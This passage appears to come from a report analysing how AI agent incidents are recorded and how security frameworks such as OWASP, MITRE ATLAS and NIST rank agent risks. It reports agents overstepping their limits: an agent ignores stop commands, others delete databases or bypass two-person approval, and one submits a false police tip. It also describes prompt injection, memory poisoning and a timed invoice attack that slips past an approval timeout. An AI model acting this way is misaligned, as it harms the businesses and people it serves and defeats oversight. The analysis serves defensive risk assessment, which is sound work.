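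Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some force, because only practice 8 is specifically about affected parties, although practice 2 includes a channel through which outsiders can report problems. That channel helps people who notice something, like the operator of a link-shortening service who contacted Anthropic, but it would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who did not know about the tip. Outsiders like the police depend on the agent's operator to find the incident and then choose to tell them.

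### What an incident report should contain

The proposal from Pustozerova and colleagues mainly concerns attacks, while the October practices do not count an incident as an SI control incident if an attack was its primary cause. A company could still use both, the practices to organise its response and the proposal to decide what evidence to collect, since many of the proposal's fields would also help explain an agent's own mistakes.

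Pustozerova and colleagues extend an earlier proposal by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for analysing incidents unrelated to security. They add memory reads and writes, because an attacker may have planted a false note months before the payment. They also add the chain of delegation, trust boundaries and the arrangement of agents, which can show whether a breach began with the person making the request, an agent that took over the job, or a faulty message between agents.

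Logs may also record actions at a level of detail that means little to an investigator. For example, a web agent's log might show that it clicked at a particular position on a page, rather than that it pressed "Approve payment". Automatically translating such records into meaningful actions is still a research problem, as is deciding how much activity before and after an incident to keep.

A third approach is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but only when certain kinds of harm actually occur. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that providers therefore don't have to report a compromised agent under this article if it causes no such harm. They probably wouldn't have to report a false tip that ended up in a spam folder either, even if the system counted as high-risk.

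### Whether accountability is a risk of its own

One can argue that accountability is only a condition for managing other risks. A missing log matters mainly when something else fails and nobody can find the cause. On this view, a company should include records among the safeguards for permissions, memory and connected agents, much as OWASP does.

Poor records can do harm even when every other part works. If the procurement agent rejects a supplier's bid for good reasons but the company cannot explain them, it may lose a legal dispute over a correct decision. Poor records can also lead a company to blame the wrong person, such as Maria if the agent runs under her account.

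These cases justify making accountability a separate risk category, which also has a practical benefit. When record-keeping is only a part of every other safeguard, each team may assume that another team is doing it. A company that treats accountability as its own risk can put someone in charge of it and test it, for example by picking one ordinary payment a month and trying to answer all four questions from the logs.

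### Full logs and privacy

The record that best explains a payment also contains Maria's messages, the supplier's bank details and confidential contract prices. European data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect, while investigators want as much context as possible. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

They want reports to cover the authentication tokens an agent used, which help show whose authority it had. These need particular care because a log that stored working tokens would expose them to thieves, as LiteLLM's logging fault showed. Storing a fingerprint of each token instead would identify it without letting a reader use it.

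Deciding how long to keep logs is also difficult. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although amendments have delayed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. In the sample payment, the agent saved the false note on 3 March and used it on 14 October, more than seven months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months would still have the note but not the record of where it came from. It could avoid this by storing the source with each note for as long as the note exists, and could still delete unrelated conversations sooner.

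A company also doesn't have to publish everything it keeps. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce an incident, and court cases. Public reports could use broad categories instead of a narrative, but a category that contains only one company still identifies that company.

Publishing only totals is not completely safe either. If a dishonest competitor files nine of the ten reports in a category, it can subtract its own from the total and learn about the tenth. An attacker might also cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information.

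If companies fear such exposure, they may report less. European aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and generally avoids punishing those who report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI incidents. That approach would suit a shared database of lessons, but the police in Philadelphia or an unpaid supplier would still need a direct report that names the organisation responsible.

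## Deriving risk categories from recorded incidents

Incident reports can help people decide which risks a framework should include. Experts can list plausible risks from memory, but they may concentrate on the attacks they work on. Incident reports can help correct this bias, but imperfectly, because some kinds of incident are much more likely than others to become public.

### From an event to a category

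Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, explain in unusual detail how they turned scattered reports into labelled records. Their registry has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Most involve generative AI, and some involve physical autonomous systems. Getting from an event to a ranked category takes six steps, and the registry covers the first five:

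1. Find reports. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and collected 602 candidates.
2. Merge duplicates. One event may appear in a vendor's advisory, a researcher's blog and several news stories. The researchers looked for shared identifiers, sources, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. This removed 115 candidates.
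3. Verify. Each record needs a source that the researchers could open and a quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. This step confirms that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is true.
4. Code the mechanism. The curator labels the kind of system, how the trouble began, who or what acted, and what happened as a result. If the source doesn't mention something, the label is "unknown".
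5. Group. Researchers either form categories from records with similar mechanisms or sort the records into categories that already exist.
6. Rank. Somebody decides which categories matter most, by counting incidents, by voting, or both. Kumar and colleagues leave this step out because they don't think their counts can support a ranking.

The merging rules can affect a ranking as much as the events do. In the registry, a campaign counts as one record however many victims or malicious files it has. The 335 malicious ClawHub skills that Koi traced to one campaign would count the same as one deleted database. If the researchers counted skills instead, the campaign would weigh 335 times as much as the deletion. One record per campaign is better for counting distinct events, but it is a poor measure of how many people were affected.

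Grouping incidents also involves judgement. Kumar and colleagues label Replit's deletion of a live database as a failure without an attacker. Abuadbba and colleagues treat the same event as a planning failure, and in another taxonomy it is an example of insufficient user control. These labels are compatible but suggest different remedies.

### Incidents as examples and incidents as votes

OWASP has used incidents in two different ways. For the Agentic Top 10, experts chose the entries and then attached incidents or demonstrated attacks to several of them, such as EchoLeak to goal hijacking. An example makes an entry easier to understand and shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't show how common the risk is. Experts can also keep an entry that has no incidents.

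The registry offers a partial test of that list. Kumar and colleagues judged 451 of their records to be within its scope, and all 451 fitted at least one of the ten entries. However, the researchers wrote the matching rules themselves, and 175 records were coded by those rules alone. The entries also overlap heavily, with an average of 2.14 codes per record and more than one code on 350 records. The list therefore seems to cover known incidents well but does not separate them cleanly.

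OWASP used recorded incidents directly to help rank the risks in its 2026 list for LLM applications, published in August (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

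Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the final ranking and incidents one quarter. The project leaders chose this weighting because the list is a consensus product, and they thought one unusual year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order and describes where the votes and the incident data differed. The table shows five of the ten entries.

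| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | How votes and incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, but outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | They agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | They agreed |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | It rose mainly because of votes |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote and near the top on incidents |

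Excessive agency means an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it should. Unbounded consumption means it uses too much computing power or money. The explanation for its rise comes from the security company Mend.io. Its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* also points out that misinformation often arises without an attacker, when the model gives a wrong answer and another system or a person acts on it.

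Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). Many other people who work on such lists also sell security products or services. They know the attacks well but have a commercial reason to emphasise risks their products address, so it is useful to check the lists against outside records.

### What the weights do

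An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, risk A scores 0.9 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, while risk B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of three quarters for votes, the results are:

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60

With equal weights, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.70, so the order reverses. The two risks tie when votes have a weight of two thirds, a little below the weight OWASP chose.

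ReversingLabs and Invicti report OWASP's weights but not how OWASP put votes and incident counts on a common scale. The choice of scale affects the gap between final scores. Suppose A has 100 incidents, B has 900, and the most common risk has 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 gives the incident scores used above. If OWASP instead divided by the total number of incidents, say 3,000, A's incident score would be about 0.03 and B's 0.30. The final scores would then be about 0.68 for A and 0.45 for B. B would be much further behind, even though incidents would still have a nominal weight of one quarter.

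The same arithmetic helps explain why prompt injection stayed in first place. If the top risk in the vote has a vote score of 1 and an incident score of 0, its final score is 0.75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two thirds to overtake it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote, so it was very unlikely to reach that level on this kind of scale. With equal weights, prompt injection would score 0.50, and the risk with the most incidents could match it even with a vote score of 0.

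Prompt injection therefore probably ranks first almost entirely because of practitioners' judgement. OWASP's incident data does not confirm that judgement, though it may well be right.

### Whether good defences explain the low count

OWASP argues that the low count of prompt injection incidents understates the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clear cases reach public databases. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

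Attackers often fail against well-trained models. In Gray Swan's public competition, only about 3% of some 272,000 attack attempts succeeded. A company that blocks an email containing injected instructions also has little reason to report it.

But as it stands, this explanation means that no count could move prompt injection down the list, because it treats a high count as evidence that the risk is serious and a low count as evidence that defenders take it seriously. Defenders also work hard on stolen credentials and malicious packages, so a consistent method would have to adjust those counts too.

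At least three other explanations are possible. One is that vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, while prompt injection often exploits a weakness that every LLM shares. The GitHub MCP exploit involved no bug in the server, so there was nothing for a vendor to patch. An attack may also be recorded under a different category. If an injected email makes an agent leak contract prices, a classifier that gives each record one label might label it sensitive information disclosure. Finally, victims may never notice the attack. In EchoLeak, the employee didn't have to open the malicious email.

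Misinformation could also have a high count partly because it is easier to notice. People can often recognise a false answer later and complain, but they may not know to report an assistant that has silently sent data elsewhere.

Wilson's own comments do not fit the explanation well. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should become more common unless companies limit the damage in other ways. OWASP's explanation would be much stronger if companies' logs recorded many serious attacks that specific safeguards had blocked. Without that evidence, the low count is only weak support for either view.

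### Realised and demonstrated harm

OWASP's incident data combines harm reports with vulnerability records, and a vulnerability can be recorded without anyone having exploited it. Kumar and colleagues separate the two, counting harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. An attack that researchers carry out on a live product counts as demonstrated if it affects nobody else. By this rule, Replit's deletion of a live database is realised harm and EchoLeak is not, even though one paper's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit.

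The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. The registry includes a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part. Kumar and colleagues count this as realised harm. They also count another demonstration, because it led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads and use in company repositories. A stricter definition might require lost data or money.

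The Amazon Q compromise would also be a borderline case. AWS and Wiz disagree about whether the malicious code executed. If running unwanted code on someone's machine counts as realised harm, the label depends on which account is right. If realised harm requires loss or damage, the case does not qualify on either account.

The registry also records how each event became public. Responsible disclosure means a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor, usually before publishing it. In the table, the middle column covers the whole registry, and the last covers only the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action.

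| How the event became public | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, generative agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 92 of 110 (84%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 87 of 92 (95%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 2 of 199 (1%) | 2 of 164 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 (3%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Total | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

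The last column leaves out cases in which the AI system was only a target, such as theft of its data, and cases in which a person acted on its output. It also leaves out physical systems that do not use generative AI, which account for 44 records, 43 of them with realised harm. This makes it the better column for questions about AI agents. Some decisions about who acted were difficult, and the researchers flagged 113 records as debatable.

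### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The registry's 24% is the share of selected public records that involve realised harm. It is not a failure rate, because the registry does not count how many times agents ran.

Suppose a procurement agent handles 10,000 invoices in a year and pays five of them wrongly. Its failure rate is 0.05%. If only one of those payments becomes public, an incident registry gains one record with realised harm, and 100% of the agent's recorded incidents involve harm. Both percentages are correct, but only the failure rate helps the company estimate how many payments will go wrong next year.

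The registry's figure can also change when agents' behavior hasn't. If researchers published another 164 flaws that had harmed nobody, the share would fall from 24% (81 of 336) to 16% (81 of 500), but this wouldn't mean that agents had become safer.

A few publishers also have a large effect on the share of records that involve realised harm. Embrace The Red, an independent research site, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involves realised harm. Excluding those records raises the share to 31%. Excluding records from the ten largest publishers raises it to 40%, but leaves only 166 records.

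The statistical intervals describe uncertainty within this collection and do not estimate how often deployed agents cause harm. A standard calculation that treats the records as independent gives a range of 20–29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled all the records from each publisher together, the range widened to 15–38%.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. The mix of records also differs between the two types, so this gap is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it appears. The figures below are sums of the researchers' counts.

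| Highest autonomy shown in the event | Records | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| A person approves important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns are almost the same in most rows. Autonomous agents may cause more harm, which would produce more records of real events. But the pattern would also appear if researchers mainly studied assistants and journalists mainly covered dramatic failures by autonomous agents. The registry data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

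### Failures without an attacker

Incident records can be used to identify which kinds of failure a test leaves out, even when they don't establish how common those failures are. The registry lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive computer commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. Only 38 of them involved a generative agent that took the action itself, but that is enough to show that such failures happen outside the laboratory.

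Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a test suite for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 tests, each with an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. The researchers matched the user tools to the kinds of system in their registry. They found that 434 tests resembled the work of enterprise assistants, 434 that of browser agents, and 186 that of coding agents. No tests matched the other nine kinds, which include memory stores and multi-agent systems.

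InjecAgent tests what it was designed to test, but a company may mistake a good score for evidence that an agent is safe in general. A procurement agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still pay an invoice twice because the payment system responded slowly.

To find that kind of fault, testers would have to change the agent's working conditions instead of adding hostile text. They could give it a duplicate invoice, let its login expire halfway through a payment, or restore an old copy of the supplier database. The registry is a good source of ideas for such tests, but its counts are a poor guide to how many tests to run for each failure because they depend so much on who published what.

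### A taxonomy built from 695 incidents

Researchers can also develop risk categories from recorded incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them. Its November taxonomy draws on two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together had 3,754 records.

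The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept 695 incidents and excluded the other 255 because the system wasn't an agent, no actual failure had occurred, or the failure did not arise from contact with people.

Two researchers wrote a short description of what went wrong in each of 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. They revised the groups more than 16 times before settling on 12 failure modes. The three stages in the table come from older guidelines for human-AI interaction, so only the modes within each stage come from the incidents.

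| Stage | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role of the agent; unclear source of information; limited visibility; insufficient control; boundary violation | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen |
| When something goes wrong | Undetected failure; no time to intervene; failed intervention or handoff; no effective repair | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
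| Over time | Drift in behaviour; overextended authority; unhealthy dependency | Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's permissions to bypass a two-person approval rule |

The categories are most useful where they separate failures that need different remedies, even if both could be classed as "data loss". A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, so the company needed a check before the deletion. The OpenClaw user had time to intervene, but the agent ignored the commands to stop, so the remedy is a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation.

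All 12 modes appeared at both low and high levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how people deploy an agent as well as on its model. This supports treating configuration as a separate source of risk. But the researchers compared different incidents and did not run the same agent under two configurations, so their argument is plausible but unproven.

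Their definition of an agent is also broad. They coded 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, including cases where chatbots gave false information or encouraged unhealthy attachment. NIST's request for information, which covered only agents that make persistent changes outside themselves, would have excluded many of these incidents. The taxonomy is therefore better for studying how people lose control of AI systems than for describing attacks on autonomous agents.

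Two researchers independently labelled 139 incidents, and their labels for the failure modes were fairly consistent. Agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The registry has no comparable measure because its second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

To test how much their search had missed, Wang and colleagues also examined 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents in total and found roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two collections. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which the researchers take as a sign that the taxonomy was complete. The sample is rather small for that conclusion. If one in eight of the missed incidents needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would still have about a 5% chance of including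 none of them.

### What incident records miss

Incident records miss events that nobody reports. Some victims fear embarrassment or legal trouble, and others do not know that anything happened. Records also miss events that are disclosed late. Claude submitted the false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic did not disclose it until October, so it could not appear in a registry that the researchers froze on 5 September.

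The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate how many events both missed, but this standard method assumes that each database found incidents independently. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both. If the databases were independent, the estimated total would be 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53, compared with the 30 that at least one of them recorded.

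But the collections are not independent, since both rely heavily on press coverage. A widely reported incident is likely to appear in both, and one that no journalist hears about will probably appear in neither. So 53 is too low as an estimate of all such incidents. Kumar and colleagues also warn that we cannot tell from duplicate reports how many events never became public.

Language and law also affect what enters the records. The registry relied on searches in English. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national response team within 24 hours. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how organisations deploy agents. If the law leads to more public records, product flaws may seem to be increasing faster than unsafe permissions because companies have to report only the flaws.

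Successful defences are even harder to find. If a daily spending limit stops a fraud, there may be no loss to report. The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records contain no information about whether a safeguard worked. Judging safeguards by how often they appear in incident reports is therefore risky.

For example, suppose criminals send 1,000 fraudulent invoices to companies that phone suppliers to confirm new bank accounts, and 50 succeed. They send another 20 to companies that do not phone, and all 20 succeed. Someone who saw only the 70 successful frauds would find that 50, or 71%, happened despite phone checks. The checks might look useless, although they stopped 95% of the fraudulent invoices sent to companies that used them.

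Records also lag behind technology. There are no incidents involving a type of agent that nobody has deployed yet, and a rare but very serious failure may leave no record for years. OWASP published its first list for LLM applications when, according to Wilson, the risks were still purely theoretical. If the project had waited for enough incidents to influence a ranking, developers would have had no list for about three years.

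## Deriving risk categories from research and expert judgement

Framework developers can reason from a diagram of the system, collect published research, attack agents in a laboratory, or ask experts to identify risks that are missing from incident records because they have not yet harmed anyone. Any of these methods can reveal a real danger early, but they can also fill a framework with dangers that never occur.

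The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give hypothetical scenarios that show how several faults might combine. Readers can check whether each step makes sense, but the scenarios are not evidence that such a chain of events has ever happened.

### Finding a threat in a diagram

Threat modelling usually starts with a diagram of the system's parts and what passes between them. For each connection, the analyst asks whether someone could read, forge, change, block or delay what passes along it. Analysts using STPA ask similar questions about control actions, whether or not there is an attacker.

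The agencies' own diagram shows an LLM connected to tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. A simple version for the procurement agent also needs the people involved:

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Agent | Emails and invoices |
| Contract database | Agent | Agreed prices |
| Agent | Memory, and back | Notes about suppliers |
| Agent | Approver | Requests to pay more than €5,000 |
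| Approver | Payment system | Yes, no, or no answer |

The last row leads to a threat that has nothing to do with hidden instructions:

1. The payment system waits for an answer from the approver, so it needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes.
2. Suppose the company wants to avoid late fees and has set the system to pay if nobody objects within two hours.
3. An attacker cannot forge the approver's answer, but can choose when the question arrives.
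4. The attacker emails a false invoice for €9,000 at 17:30 on a Friday, and the agent requests approval.
5. The system pays at 19:30. The approver sees the request on Monday.

The attacker still needs an invoice that the agent will accept, but the human check meant to catch expensive mistakes has stopped working without anybody attacking it directly. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists the same weakness, including the Friday request with a two-hour limit, and proposes rejecting a request when time runs out. A genuine urgent invoice would then wait until Monday unless the company names a second approver.

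The diagram shows that the attack would work if the company had this rule. It doesn't show how many companies have such a rule, or whether criminals would attempt the attack. An analyst can also miss whatever the diagram leaves out. For example, a diagram of Copilot without the employee's browser would not have shown how EchoLeak got the data out.

### What laboratory attacks add

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an attack that looks possible on paper works on real models. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment on memory poisoning in which the attacker could only send the agent ordinary-looking queries. The attacker planted a harmful memory in over 95% of attempts, and the attack reached its goal in 70%. This makes the threat to the procurement agent's memory much more credible, because a supplier who can send emails has similar access.

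Some results would be hard to guess from a diagram. In another cited experiment, direct prompt injection succeeded 41.2% of the time, while malicious requests from another agent succeeded 82.4% of the time. A model could refuse a command from a person and then carry out the same command for another agent. The diagram would show that the two agents are connected, but not that one is more likely to carry out a malicious request from the other than from a person.

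Laboratory results depend heavily on what the researchers measure. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments on how to arrange a group of agents. In one, an attacker intercepted and altered messages, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. In the other, the researchers measured how much invented personal data leaked, and chains were among the safer arrangements. The results are compatible, but a framework that simply called chains "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong about one of these risks. In one of the message-tampering tests, an attack succeeded if it changed the answers to multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from changing a payment.

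Researchers also keep studying the same attacks. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that tested attacks on agents and released code, data or other materials. Sixteen involved single agents and six involved groups. Most of the work concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and tools. Attacks on human oversight, such as the Friday invoice, received less attention. Baek and colleagues limit this finding to the studies they selected, and work without public materials may fill some of the gaps.

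### How researchers built three frameworks

Arora and Hastings' seven-layer MAAIS framework, the 4C framework and the September 2026 taxonomy all cover risks to agents, but their categories have very different origins.

| | MAAIS | 4C | September 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A gap the researchers saw in existing frameworks | A comparison with human society | 66 studies of threats to agents |
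| Source of the categories | Layers of defence, designed after a literature review | Social counterparts to parts of an agent system | Labels the researchers gave to published threats |
| Check | Match with MITRE ATLAS tactics | An invented team of incident-response agents | Comparison with 22 studies that attacked agents |
| What the check leaves open | Whether the layers stop attacks | Whether people would classify real incidents consistently | Threats that nobody has studied |

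Arora and Hastings used design science research, in which researchers define a practical problem, set objectives for a solution, build it and evaluate it. They searched the literature for terms such as "agentic AI risks", preferring work from 2022 onwards, and used what they found to design the layers. This is a reasonable way to produce something a security team can use, but their evaluation is weak.

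The evaluation matches the layers to twelve ATLAS tactics but omits others, including resource development, in which attackers prepare what they need, and the staging of attacks on a machine learning model, which is one of the tactics most specific to AI. The twelve it includes, such as gaining access, stealing credentials and escalating privileges, would describe an attack on almost any computer network. The layers are also so broad that it is hard to imagine a tactic that would match none of them, and infrastructure alone matches five of the twelve. A better test would be to have a team that did not design the layers use them to secure an agent, and then to attack that agent.

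The 4C framework is conceptual. Abuadbba and colleagues start from the ways societies protect themselves, such as immunity, social norms and law, and look for equivalents among agents. They then fill their four categories with threats from earlier research.

Comparing agents with people can suggest experiments that might not come to mind from a software diagram. For example, the comparison would lead one to expect diffusion of responsibility, which Srinivasan and colleagues observed in teams of coding agents. But it can also mislead, because agents running on one model may all make the same choice where people would differ. The analogy is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each still needs to be tested on actual agents.

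The September 2026 taxonomy is the easiest to trace, because readers can look up the studies behind each label. Baek and colleagues searched six databases and repositories and followed citations forwards and backwards. They excluded attacks on LLMs that involved nothing specific to agents, so an ordinary jailbreak counted only if it affected something like planning, memory or tool use. They then recorded what each attack targeted, where it entered and what damage it did, and merged overlapping descriptions into 32 threat families.

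This method can't find a threat that nobody has written about. Baek and colleagues partly make up for this by consulting OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which may describe attacks before academic papers do. The researchers also examined eleven security benchmarks, but ten come from studies already among the 22, so the benchmarks add little separate evidence.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a comparison of 16 frameworks as a response to NIST's request for information. Their organisation, Crew Scaler, had no framework of its own among the 16. They worked as follows:

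1. They assembled a technical description of multi-agent systems, with 86 chapters and thousands of pages.
2. They prompted generative AI to look for threats in each component, connection and way of operating. The model had to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI models. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope.
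4. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.
5. They scored every framework on every item, which required 3,088 scores. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific safeguard.

A framework "covers" an item if it scores at least 2 on it. OWASP's agentic security documents covered the most items, 126 of the 193 (65.3%). The table gives the size of each category and the framework with the highest average score in it. CDAO is the US Defense Department's AI office, which published a toolkit for generative AI, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

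| Category | Items | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
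| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

Non-determinism was the weakest category, with an average score of 1.231 across all 16 frameworks. A non-deterministic agent may behave differently when given the same input twice, so it may fail a test tomorrow that it passes today. Data leakage was the next weakest at 1.340, followed by trust exploitation at 1.369. Memory poisoning had the highest average, 1.578.

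No framework scored above 1 on five of the items:

- attacks that exploit an agent's attempts to save resources
- data leakage through the state of a Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that samples many possible sequences of actions
- unpredictable results from the same planning method
- unpredictable results from hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones
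- "other" risks from the exploitation of trust between agents

The last item is a leftover heading, so frameworks are unlikely to cover it directly. Three of the others matter only to companies whose agents use particular planning methods. The list is therefore a poor guide to what most companies should worry about, although it may be useful to researchers.

### How 65.3% fits with "no majority"

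The abstract of the comparison says no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. This can't be literally true if OWASP covers 65.3% of the list. The overall figure is an average of the nine category figures, weighted by the number of items in each, so if OWASP covered at most half of every category, it could cover at most half of the list.

The scores for identity and provenance show the same thing. OWASP averages 2.16 over 19 items, for a total of 41 points, which is 22 more than if every item had scored 1. Each item can add at most two of those extra points, so at least 11 of the 19 items, a majority, must have scored 2 or more.

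In a later caption, Nguyen and colleagues give a version of the claim that does fit the numbers, which is that no category reaches an average of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks. They treat 1.6 as the point where a majority of frameworks offer meaningful coverage. So the finding is about the frameworks as a group. OWASP covers most of some categories, but the typical framework does not.

Even the 1.6 threshold is only a rough sign of a majority, because the same average can result from wide but shallow guidance or from a few thorough documents. Memory poisoning's average of 1.578 could mean that 58% of the scores were 2 and the rest were 1, so that most would count as coverage. It could also mean that only 29% were 3 and the rest were 1.

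### Who reviewed the threats

Nguyen and colleagues say in their abstract that "domain experts" validated the threats, but their method describes a first review by one certified professional. At five minutes for each of 1,700 candidates, that review would take about 140 hours. A single reviewer can remove obvious mistakes but will have blind spots, and this reviewer's certificate comes from a company whose products feature heavily in the technical description. Nguyen and colleagues also planned a literature search for every candidate, which would be a better check, but they had not finished it when they published. They describe the threats as plausible and not necessarily confirmed in any product.

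OWASP's expert review is stronger because it has more than 100 contributors and a separate review board. Larger groups can still share a commercial bias, but their members are less likely to all miss the same technical error.

The scores also need checking by a second person, because it is a matter of judgement whether a general instruction to "monitor the system" gives moderate coverage of a specific attack. If two people scored the same frameworks separately, as Wang and colleagues did with some of their incident labels, readers could see how much the ranking depends on the scorer.

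Step 2 also puts some frameworks at a disadvantage. The prompts were meant to exclude risks that NIST had already addressed, and they listed its AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks among the documents to avoid repeating. Nguyen and colleagues then scored those two documents together against the resulting list and found that they covered 48.7% of it. NIST would probably have scored higher on a list with more of the familiar risks. The comparison is therefore a fairer test of how well frameworks address the newer problems of connected agents than of their overall quality.

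### Whether a mention counts as protection

A score of 2 includes indirect guidance, which has a large effect on the results. The table separates items with any coverage from those with a direct safeguard. ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services, lists threats and matching defences. The framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) helps auditors examine federal agencies' use of AI.

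| Framework | Items with a score of 2 or 3 | Items with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| GAO | 40.9% | 0% |

If only direct safeguards counted, OWASP would still lead, but with about one item in seven instead of two in three. MITRE ATLAS would move from fourth place to second.

GAO's framework dates from 2021, before the current generation of agents, and Nguyen and colleagues say that it contains no specific technical controls. It still covers 79 items because its general requirements for monitoring, traceability and human supervision apply to many risks. By contrast, a Cisco security analysis of a protocol for communication between agents specifies concrete measures such as digital signatures and protection against replayed messages. It scores above 1 on only 28 items, or about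 15%, because it deals with one protocol. The Cisco document is more useful for a company that wants to stop forged messages between its procurement and payment agents.

A long list favours broad documents and large collections. Nguyen and colleagues scored OWASP's work as a suite of five documents, so a company that reads only the OWASP Agentic Top 10 may not get the suite's 65.3% coverage.

Coverage also depends on how risks are divided into items. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation make up 102 of the 193 items, while injection has only seven. A framework with an excellent safeguard for every injection item and nothing else would have 3.6% coverage. Within non-determinism, four items describe largely the same problem in different agent-building software: one for LangChain and LangGraph, and one each for AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel. A framework that avoids naming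 products could miss all four.

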